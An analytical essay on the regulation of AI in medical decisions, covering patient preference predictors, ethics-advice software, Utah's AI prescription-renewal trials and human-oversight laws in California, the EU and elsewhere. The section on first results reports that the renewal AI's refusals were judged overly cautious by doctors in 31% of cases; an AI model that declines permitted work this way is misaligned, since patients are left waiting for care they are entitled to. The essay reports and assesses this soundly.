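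An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this kind of bias. Suppose two predictors are each wrong for 30 out of 100 patients. The first wrongly predicts refusal for 25 of them and acceptance for five, while the second does the reverse. Both are equally accurate, but following the first would let 20 more people die against their wishes. Developers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately for each major group of patients. Neither the hospital nor the insurer should be able to adjust the model or its cut-off.

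### Software that gives ethical advice

Sometimes nobody knows what a patient would have wanted, or her wishes conflict with other duties. Large hospitals may then call in a clinical ethicist. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) gives the example of a woman with advanced dementia who develops cancer. Chemotherapy might shrink the tumour, but the benefit would probably be modest and the treatment would make her remaining life much less comfortable. An ethicist would help the staff weigh these effects and explain their decision to others.

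In 2022 Lukas Meier and colleagues presented METHAD, a prototype that gives ethical advice on such cases. It uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which some points represent values such as autonomy and beneficence (doing the patient good), and weighted links show how strongly one point affects another. In the general method Byrnes and Robinson describe, developers give a program descriptions of cases and proposed treatments, along with clinical ethicists' consensus verdict on each. The program adjusts itself until its answers match the verdicts. Developers then test it on new cases without showing it the verdicts.

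This method has a limitation similar to that of the 70% prediction, because it treats agreement among ethicists as the right answer. It also needs cases on which ethicists agree, but hospitals are most likely to want help when ethicists disagree.

Byrnes and Robinson's first objection is about transparency. One of them, an ethicist, advised on the case of a 17-year-old, HIV positive since birth, who began refusing his antiretroviral drugs while in hospital for something minor. His refusal distressed the nurses, but so did the thought of forcing him. The ethicist explained that staff may sometimes force a single life-saving dose on a patient, but this boy would need the drugs twice a day indefinitely, so treatment could not work for long without his cooperation.

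A program might also have recommended respecting his refusal, and METHAD's design could show staff that autonomy had outweighed beneficence. Byrnes and Robinson say this would explain no more than saying that a football team won because it scored more points. The nurses would still not know why autonomy mattered more in this case. Byrnes and Robinson argue that asking a language model to justify the program's answer would not help, because the model would produce a rationalisation, like an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean so that he can play golf and then looks up respectable medical reasons for it.

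This is a good objection to accepting the program's answer on trust, but a less convincing one to using AI as a source of arguments. The point about forcing drugs on the boy twice a day would be equally sound if a language model had produced it, and the nurses could assess it without knowing how the model worked. But they would then be following an argument they understood, and the program's original answer would have added very little.

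Their second objection is a dilemma about authority. If staff may ignore the program, they will probably follow it only when they already agree with it, so consulting it is pointless. If they must follow it, nobody can stop a recommendation that is wrong because of a typing error or an unusual case. A human ethicist could check every answer, but hospitals would mainly buy the program to avoid paying an ethicist.

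Staff may ignore human ethicists too. Byrnes and Robinson reply that an ethicist offers reasons, which staff feel some pressure to answer, and can ask about facts that nobody thought to enter into a form. Still, the first half of the dilemma seems overstated. If the program recommended against forcing treatment, even without an explanation, a team about to do so might reconsider and telephone an ethicist at another hospital. That would be a modest benefit to a rural hospital with no ethicist of its own.

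### Who would still decide

Both preference predictors would leave the decision with people. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the P4's designers, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors can give its predictions some weight without following them blindly. Relatives would combine a prediction with what they know of the patient, and clinicians would explain how reliable it is. A doctor might also cite the prediction when she thinks a relative is ignoring the patient's wishes. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a P4 should be shown to be more accurate than surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgment or settle disputes. An accuracy of about 70% does not meet that condition.

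The case for a predictor is stronger when a patient has no relatives. TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) explains that in an acute emergency her doctors may then have to act in her best interests. A prediction might be their only evidence of her wishes.

METHAD would leave relatives a smaller role. In the arrangement Byrnes and Robinson describe, clinical staff enter the facts and receive the advice, so a daughter's knowledge of her mother would affect the advice only if someone entered it. Clinicians would keep the decision unless the hospital made the advice binding, which would take much of it from them.

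With any of these systems, courts would still decide cases where relatives and doctors cannot agree or where the law requires a judge's approval. A judge might consider a prediction as evidence, but some courts have demanded evidence about the particular patient. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing proof of an unconscious woman's own wishes before her parents could stop her tube feeding. A finding that 70% of similar people would refuse treatment would probably not meet that standard, but John's email might.

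## What a licence for an AI system should permit

A state that lets software prescribe has to decide in advance for thousands of patients, whereas a judge in a case like *Cruzan* weighs evidence about one. The exact terms of the state's permission therefore matter a great deal. Utah is a detailed example, because it has authorised several such systems and publishes its contracts with the companies.

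Utah uses a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator suspends named rules for a company during a supervised trial. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can suspend a rule only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. A trial lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each.

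### Renewing a prescription through Doctronic

Doctronic signed its contract in October 2025 and launched the service publicly in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite its title. It lists 192 drugs that the AI may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. They include statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers, blood thinners and ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen, but not controlled substances such as opioids. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

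The woman who takes lisinopril could use this service. She would open a free account, prove her identity through an outside company and photograph her pill bottle. The AI would check the prescription against Surescripts records and pass her case to a doctor if it found a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it would ask whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the recommended blood tests. It would also ask about her other drugs and supplements, so she could mention the ibuprofen. If her answers fitted the guidelines, the renewal would go to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. She or the pharmacist could ask for a human doctor to review it.

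In January the company charged $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that primary care doctors receive no alert about renewals and that patients have to tell them, although the company does send the refill data to Surescripts.

The process depends heavily on what she remembers, because Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed but not her potassium level. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) concedes that this kind of information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic handles. The office still decided against making Doctronic obtain each patient's full medical record, because it feared that adults without a primary care provider, by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah, would lose access. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or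 book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refused.

Doctors normally order periodic blood tests for people on lisinopril, metformin, levothyroxine or spironolactone, and all four are on the list. This makes it hard to accept the office's other argument, that full records would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memorandum itself proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, and questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. Utah has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

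### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's licensing division promised not to treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal was to be the named prescriber and who had no direct contact with the patient. The contract exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, though Doctronic must log each step of the AI's decisions for review.

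The state has given up much of its power to discipline Doctronic's named prescriber for allowing their name to appear on a renewal that no doctor read. The office's public assurance to patients that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched" is therefore not quite right for this doctor. A patient could still sue the doctor, but the name on the prescription gives her less professional accountability than she might expect.

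Patients also keep their ordinary right to sue the company. But Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now forbids companies in its trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

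### Whether renewals already go out unreviewed

The contract reduces human review in stages. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later the AI sends renewals directly, and doctors check every one afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, then a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The contract originally let the AI start sending renewals directly after 250 patients. Utah now requires each group of medications to reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the AI office must approve the change.

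Some early reports said the AI was already renewing prescriptions without doctors, but they were describing the plan. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, according to AP, and the trial was in its first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Hungarian news site Origo gave the same account in October, in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Widespread unreviewed renewals are also unlikely because the AI had completed fewer than 600 refills by September, so at most two groups of medications could have reached 250.

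Even if doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, that would be modest evidence of safety. After n renewals with no dangerous ones, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which for 250 renewals is 12 in every 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 renewals without a dangerous one. The evidence would be weaker still for uncommon drugs, since 250 renewals of heart and blood-pressure drugs might include 60 for lisinopril and none for verapamil.

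### The licensing board's protest

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the service only after it had opened, and called for its immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April. The 11 members who signed the letter argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The heads of its licensing division and AI office replied, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that a doctor was reviewing every refill and that the service therefore already met the standard of care. They added that the board's role is advisory.

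Their reply addressed the danger to patients in April, but the board also objected to a plan to remove the doctor's review later. However, the board made ordinary refills sound more careful than they often are. As the office notes in its memorandum, doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may also give an emergency refill of many drugs, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office acknowledges that a local pharmacist may know the patient, which the AI does not.

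The board's complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because the board licenses doctors but had no say in a service that does part of a doctor's job. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The board and the AI office have since formed a working group that discusses proposals before the state approves them.

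### The first results

Utah published results from the trial's first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors thought it was right in 69% of these and overly cautious in 31%.

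Out of 1,000 cases, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve about 22. The AI would also send 280 cases to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Those 87 would waste some of the time the service is supposed to save doctors, but a dangerous renewal is much worse.

The way the 97% figure was calculated favours the AI. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. Nobody knows how many of the first doctor's approvals a second doctor would have questioned. Both doctors also relied on information the AI gathered, so neither would know about a high potassium result that the AI had not found.

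Doctronic's own doctors carried out these reviews, although the state has begun an independent review. The office told the licensing board in its slides, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that the reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors can agree because both lack the same fact. The 72% figure is also hard to reconcile with the later count, in which the AI completed only about a quarter of refill requests. Perhaps many requests ended before the AI could make a recommendation, for example because the drug was not on the list.

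The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the May results would then come from a version of the software no longer in use.

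### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions written by an AI instead of a doctor. A patient scans her face with the company's app and enters her medical history. The AI scores the severity of her acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The service is for adults with mild or moderate acne, and its rules exclude patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

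| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed | Diagnose acne and prescribe eight creams and gels |
| Doctors approve prescriptions first | First 250 in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| Doctors check every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors check a monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
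| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed contract | At least 95% |

In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions. HealthDay reports that the company met the licensing board before the state approved its trial, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. To move to the next stage, Nolla must also show that its AI identified every patient the rules exclude. Doctronic's contract lists what to measure but sets no pass mark. If Utah applied Nolla's 95% standard to Doctronic's first results, Doctronic would fail if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but pass if either doctor's approval were enough.

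The AI office becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo. This rule is a better guide to how much freedom software should have than whether a prescription is new. Starting a treatment seems riskier than continuing one, because no clinician has examined the patient. A woman who asks for an acne cream might have rosacea instead, or not know that she is pregnant. But the wrong cream usually causes redness or peeling, and she can stop using it, while a mistaken renewal of apixaban, a blood thinner, could cause a fatal bleed in someone who has developed a stomach ulcer.

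Three other companies have trials. Legion Health may renew some psychiatric drugs, and August AI may renew drugs for other long-term conditions. According to Holland & Knight, Expect Fitness may use AI to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists will review at first. KPCW reports that August AI's trial will have outside evaluators and make better use of medical records, two lessons from the Doctronic trial.

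### Whether federal law allows it

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. If it is a medical device, the FDA would normally have to authorise it before patients could use it. Sara Gerke, who examined the trial with Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asks whether it is such a device and whether software may prescribe at all. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, she says what is happening in Utah "might be a violation" of federal law.

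The federal definition of a device can cover software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for its advice and need not mainly rely on it. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support interprets this exemption and is more permissive than the earlier version, for example towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But the guidance concerns advice to professionals, so it would not exempt software that interviews a patient and sends an order to her pharmacy. While doctors approve every renewal, Doctronic could try to argue that its AI only advises them. That argument would be much weaker once renewals went out before a doctor had reviewed them.

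In January the FDA declined to comment on the trial, saying the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In July it told AP it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, thinks it might leave the question to states, as it has with medical marijuana. This would let the trial continue without making it lawful, and a later administration could reverse the decision.

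Federal law requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law", and the dispute about AI prescribing is over what that phrase means. Gerke reads it as a licensed human. Utah could reply that every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, who approves it either directly or through a protocol for the AI, much like a standing order for vaccines. But the nurse who follows a standing order is also a licensed human, whereas a patient might take the tablets before anyone licensed has looked at the AI's renewal.

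A state could strengthen its position by licensing the AI, since states generally decide who may prescribe. Utah has only promised not to enforce its licensing rules, which does not make anyone "licensed by law". A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber, but only if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the software.

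### Licensing a company or authorising a function

The Cicero Institute's model bill would license a company as a provider of AI clinical services. AP reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license such services, many based on Cicero's template. The AMA's October 2026 framework instead starts from the function an AI system performs and bases the system's authority on evidence. These approaches and Utah's trials also differ in who is in charge.

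| | Utah's trials | Cicero's bill | AMA's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives permission | One company, for named tasks | A company, as a provider | A system, for a defined function |
| Who may be sued | The company and the named doctor | Mainly the company and its medical director | Whoever could have prevented the harm, under the AMA's separate liability brief |
| Who sets the limits | The AI office and the licensing division | The state, through the licence | The health-care provider that uses the system |
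| What evidence it needs | Mostly agreement with doctors in early cases | Whatever the state requires for a licence | Evidence that the system performs that function well |
| Who can withdraw permission | The AI office, at any time | The state | The health-care provider that uses the system |

With a company licence, patients would know whom to sue, a board could investigate complaints from every clinic that used the system, and small clinics would not have to evaluate software themselves, which many could not do well. But the licence's value depends on what a company must prove. One model in Utah's slides, similar to the licence that Bergman and colleagues propose, would require FDA-evaluated training, a state-monitored "digital residency", and continuing enforcement.

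The case for licensing an AI system by function is that skill at one medical task is weak evidence of skill at another, at least for software. A doctor's licence is so general that a dermatologist may legally treat heart failure. States can tolerate this because doctors usually know roughly where their competence ends, and because hospitals add their own limits, such as allowing a surgeon to do only some operations. Software can be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one. The eye-screening system IDx-DR, for example, was good at detecting diabetic retinopathy but often missed a possible sign of glaucoma, which it was not built to detect. A licence covering both conditions would have let it screen for glaucoma without evidence that it could.

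A licence could also give one system different degrees of authority for different tasks. A program might renew lisinopril without a doctor's approval for patients with a recent normal potassium result, propose renewals of apixaban for a doctor to approve, and only gather facts from someone who reports chest pain. If it began to miss bleeding in patients on apixaban, a regulator could withdraw its permission to propose those renewals and still let it renew lisinopril.

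Under the AMA's June policy, AI should never decide autonomously, so evidence could presumably justify giving a system a larger role as an assistant but not letting it act alone. Someone can accept the AMA's principle about evidence without accepting this limit. If a system renewed 3,000 lisinopril prescriptions in a row without a dangerous mistake, it would be odd to call that evidence relevant but never let it change who decides.

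Proving each function separately would take a reasonable amount of time for a common drug, though companies might object that it is too long. If a doctor needs three minutes to check a renewal, 3,000 checks take 150 hours, which is modest for permission to treat a whole state. For rare drugs, the company might never collect enough cases, and it would be reasonable for a doctor to keep renewing those prescriptions.

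### When small permissions add up

Michelle Mello's warning about scope creep applies especially to permissions for single functions. Each new permission may look like a small step from the last, so nobody has to justify them all together. Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions within a year, and the office asked the licensing board in its slides to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, the class that includes Ozempic, once the system has proved safe and effective.

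Functions that are safe individually can also be less safe in combination. Suppose one system interviews patients, another diagnoses them, and three more choose a drug, set the dose and decide when to renew it. If each is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right for only about 90% of patients (0.98^5). A regulator that approved each function at 98% might not have approved the whole service at 90%.

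A company licence could grant all five functions at once, so it has the same problem. The better remedy is to treat a combination of functions as a new function that needs its own trial. The permission should also lapse after a set time or a substantial change to the software, so that the company has to justify it again. Utah already sets time limits. Its AI office must also report to the legislature every year on the agreements in force, which would be a good occasion to examine what they permit in combination.

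Withdrawing a permission may also become harder as patients depend more on the service. Utah can end a trial at any time, which would cause little trouble if the service had handled only a few hundred renewals. If 50,000 people relied on it and clinics had cut the staff who used to handle refills, ending it suddenly could leave many patients without their tablets. The state could prevent this by making each company keep enough doctors under contract to take over its renewals for a few months.

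## Laws that require a human to remain in charge

Utah allowed AI prescribing by agreeing not to enforce some of its own rules. Many other governments have passed laws to keep a person involved in medical decisions. Depending on the law, that person may have to be present, be able to judge the case independently, make the decision, explain it, or hear the patient's challenge to it.

Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee the others. A doctor who approves 200 renewals without reading them is present, but she could not explain any of them. It therefore helps to ask whether an inspector could tell if a clinic was obeying the law, and whether the law leaves the patient with someone who can justify and change the decision or only someone who signs off on it.

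### Requiring a licensed person to be present

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering psychotherapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "make independent therapeutic decisions". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Illinois also forbids therapists to use AI to "detect emotions or mental states", even if they check the results, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*.

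Other states set different limits. Nevada bars companies from offering mental health chatbots and generally limits therapists to using AI for administrative tasks. Colorado's HB 26-1195 doesn't ban the chatbots but forbids companies to present AI as a therapist. It also lets AI draft treatment plans for a clinician to review and approve. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

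If a law requires a human to be present, an inspector can check compliance by signing up for the service and seeing who answers. But a therapist could meet that requirement while reading out replies written by software, so her client would not get a human's judgement.

China's 2022 rules for online medical care apply a similar idea to prescribing. The doctor who sees the patient must issue the prescription personally. AI may not stand in for the doctor, and nobody may use it to generate prescriptions automatically, so a service like Doctronic's could not send out renewals without a doctor. Doctors must also verify their identity before seeing patients online. This lets a regulator check who was logged in, but a login shows only that the doctor was there. If software suggests a drug and the doctor issues the prescription two seconds later, she can claim to have issued it personally, though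 a regulator might reply that the software generated it.

### California's AB 1979

Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), it requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI informs a patient's care. They may not let AI "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

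The bill was originally much stricter. In March it would have barred AI from any activity that requires a professional's judgement, according to Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). Taken literally, that would have stopped radiologists from using software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. By late April the bill allowed such tools, but it prohibited clinical decisions "based solely" on their output and required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision. Legislators then changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise", and by July they had also dropped the ban on decisions based solely on AI.

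Hospitals had pressed for changes to the bill. Writing for the California Hospital Association, Farouk (2026) urged the Assembly in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* to vote against the May version, arguing that AI tools only assist clinicians. The association had become neutral by the time Newsom signed the bill, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

The changes matter most when a doctor approves decisions in batches. Suppose software at a California clinic recommends 200 prescription renewals one afternoon. The clinic breaks the new law if the software sends them to pharmacies itself, because the AI has then prescribed independently, or if a receptionist approves them on the software's instructions.

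If a doctor approves all 200 renewals with one click, the answer is less clear. The April draft would have covered this, because she used no judgement of her own and relied only on the software. Under the final text, the clinic can reply that she retained the ability to judge, because she was free to open any record and reject any renewal. A regulator might argue that the AI had in effect prescribed independently, but the law doesn't specify how much a doctor must do before the decision counts as hers.

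The clinic would be in a weaker position if it had made proper review impossible. Reviewing 200 renewals at three minutes each would take ten hours. If the clinic gave the doctor one hour, she would have 18 seconds for each, and a regulator could fairly say the clinic had not taken reasonable steps. It could say the same if the screen had no button for rejecting a renewal, or if a manager penalised doctors who disagreed with the software. Inspectors could learn all this from rotas, software settings and personnel files.

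The best defence of the final wording is that an inspector can see a doctor's working conditions but not her reasoning. Still, a log that shows 200 approvals in one click is strong evidence that nobody reviewed them. The April draft could therefore have been enforced in the worst cases, though nobody could have said whether a doctor who spent 20 seconds on each file had relied "solely" on the software.

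The doctor who clicked to approve might be in trouble even if her clinic was not. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a natural person, meaning a human being, may practise medicine in the state, and that a doctor needs an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason before she prescribes. The board could therefore discipline her under older law for approving renewals she had not read. AB 1979 puts its duty on the clinic, but it names the medical boards as enforcers against physicians and sets no specific penalty for a clinic that overloads its doctors. The physician could end up as what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person blamed when an automated system she had little control over fails.

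Summaries of AB 1979 can make it sound stronger than it is. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) tells health-care companies that a provider must exercise independent judgement, under a heading about the clinician making the final call. A patient who read this might assume that a doctor had considered her case, but the law does not guarantee that.

Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against staff for overriding clinical software or relying on it. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that they were no longer liable because a clinician had failed to override the software. Newsom objected that it was impractical to test whether retaliation was "solely based on" a worker's decision to override or rely on the software, and that the labor commissioner lacked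 the medical expertise to judge standards of care. These are reasonable complaints about enforcement, but without some protection, a nurse may follow software she disagrees with rather than risk her job.

AB 1979 may also restrict some useful software. The eye-screening system IDx-DR refers patients without a doctor's review, and the law has no exception for FDA-authorised devices. California clinics may have to stop using it this way if such a referral counts as a diagnosis, which only licensed people can make in the state. It would be odd if the law stopped one of the best-tested uses of autonomous AI but allowed the 200 unread renewals.

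Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, warned that a human in the loop is "not a panacea" and cited Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with deliberately biased AI.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also protects the ability to judge, but it first places duties on manufacturers, which must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under a separate article, hospitals and other organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

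The EU's rule requires human oversight that suits the system's risks and degree of autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve each case. Software that screened retinas on its own could probably comply if trained staff monitored its results and could switch it off. In that respect the rule is less strict than California's ban on independent performance.

Much of Article 14 is fairly easy to check. Before a company sells a system, an assessor can see whether the screen shows the software's confidence level and whether a doctor can easily reverse a recommendation. The requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias is harder to check. A manufacturer can put a warning in the manual, but the chest X-ray experiment suggests that doctors may follow bad advice anyway.

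Amendments that came into force in July 2026 delayed the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. A hospital could therefore use an older system for years without Article 14 applying to it, although the EU's medical device rules would still apply.

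### Laws on insurers' denials

Health insurance laws go further and specify who must make the decision. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do that, "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

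This wording would prohibit the kind of batch denial alleged against Cigna. A doctor who rejected 500 claims without opening a file could not have considered any patient's history, and the insurer's computer logs would show that no file was opened. Cigna denied that its PxDx program was an algorithm, but that defence would not help an insurer under SB 1120, which also covers any "other software tool". The law is easier to enforce than a general demand for independent judgement because it specifies what the doctor has to look at.

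SB 815, a 2025 Texas law, restricts the software more strictly. Companies that review claims for insurers may not use an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", and the state's insurance commissioner may inspect their use of such systems at any time. The word "partly" seems to cover software that only recommends a denial. Suppose a program predicts that a man will need 17 days of rehabilitation, and a doctor who has read his file ends his care on day 17. Under SB 1120, the insurer could say that the doctor reviewed and considered his case. In Texas, it would also have to show that the prediction played no part in the denial, which would be hard if the prediction had been on her screen.

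The Texas rule could make some denials worse. For example, if software correctly detected that a proposed drug was dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, an insurer might hesitate to show its reviewer the warning. This drawback seems small, because the treating doctor could still receive the same warning.

National Law Review counts Colorado's HB 26-1139 among the laws that stop health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement. The law takes effect in January 2027 and also stops plans from paying for psychotherapy by AI. The involvement requirement is fairly weak if a clinician can satisfy it with a signature, so its effect will depend largely on how regulators apply it.

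None of these state laws would have protected Gene Lokken, whose Medicare Advantage plan came under federal rules. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would restrict automated denials in Medicare Advantage and in group health plans.

All these laws leave a reviewer dependent on her employer. Under the kind of pressure alleged in the nH Predict case, she might read a patient's entire file and still deny care to protect her job.

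### The veto of SB 903

California nearly adopted a similar rule for psychotherapy. SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). It would have stopped companies from advertising chatbot conversations as psychotherapy. It would also have barred AI from making therapeutic decisions or detecting emotions "without review and approval by a licensed professional", according to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026). The same requirement would have covered diagnoses, treatment plans and triage.

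Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. He objected that its broad definitions could harm legitimate clinical tools not intended to replace psychotherapy. He thought the bill would "limit a clinician's use of tools" even with its exception for reviewed output, for example by requiring professionals to approve routine screening results directly. He still supported the bill's aims and invited the legislature to send him a narrower version. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, has said he will try again.

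The complaint about screening has some merit. Clinics often give new patients a nine-question depression questionnaire, which a receptionist can score, and follow up anyone who scores 10 or more out of 27. If AI used the same answers to decide who should see a therapist, SB 903 might have required a professional to approve every result. The objection is much weaker for diagnoses and treatment plans, where a therapist would normally think about the individual patient anyway. Colorado and Maine have enacted rules close to SB 903, so their clinics may soon show how burdensome such approval is.

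### Requiring an explanation

France's bioethics law of August 2021 includes rules for medical devices whose algorithms have learned from very large data sets. These rules are mostly about what doctors and patients must know. A health professional who decides to use such a device must ensure that the patient has been told about it and, where appropriate, about the interpretation it produced. The professional must also have access to the patient's data and the results, and the designers must ensure that the system is explainable to its users.

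The law can help a patient take part in a decision. A woman who knows that software rated her tumour as aggressive can ask why or request a second opinion. It is also easy to check whether a clinic told her. But a clinic might satisfy an inspector with one sentence on a consent form, and explaining how a system works in general may not explain its result for her. The provision also doesn't require her doctor to reach an independent conclusion. It covers only systems that learned from data, so it would exclude a renewal program with hand-written rules, even though that program's decisions would be easier to explain.

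EU privacy law sets a stricter standard for some automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. A clinic could do the same by telling the woman who takes lisinopril that the software would have renewed her prescription if her last blood test had been less than a year old. This would be more useful to her than a description of neural networks, because she could then have the test.

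### When a score is itself the decision

The right to that explanation depends on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators have named decisions about access to health services as an example. The right has exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but she can then generally give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Decisions that use health data face tighter limits and usually need either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

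The word "solely" creates the same problem as it did in California, because a company could have an employee click "approve" and claim that a human had decided. European regulators state in their guidance that token involvement does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice considered a subtler way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

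The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would be left without an explanation of their score, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made.

The judgment therefore gives legal weight to de facto authority, at least in lending. It also undermines Di Nucci's reply to McDougall that a system that only advises leaves the decision to other people. Suppose a German hospital buys predictions of how long each patient will need rehabilitation, and its staff nearly always end treatment on the predicted day. By the same reasoning, the prediction might count as the decision. The company that made it would then owe the patient an explanation, and the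 hospital could not avoid this by having a doctor sign the discharge form.

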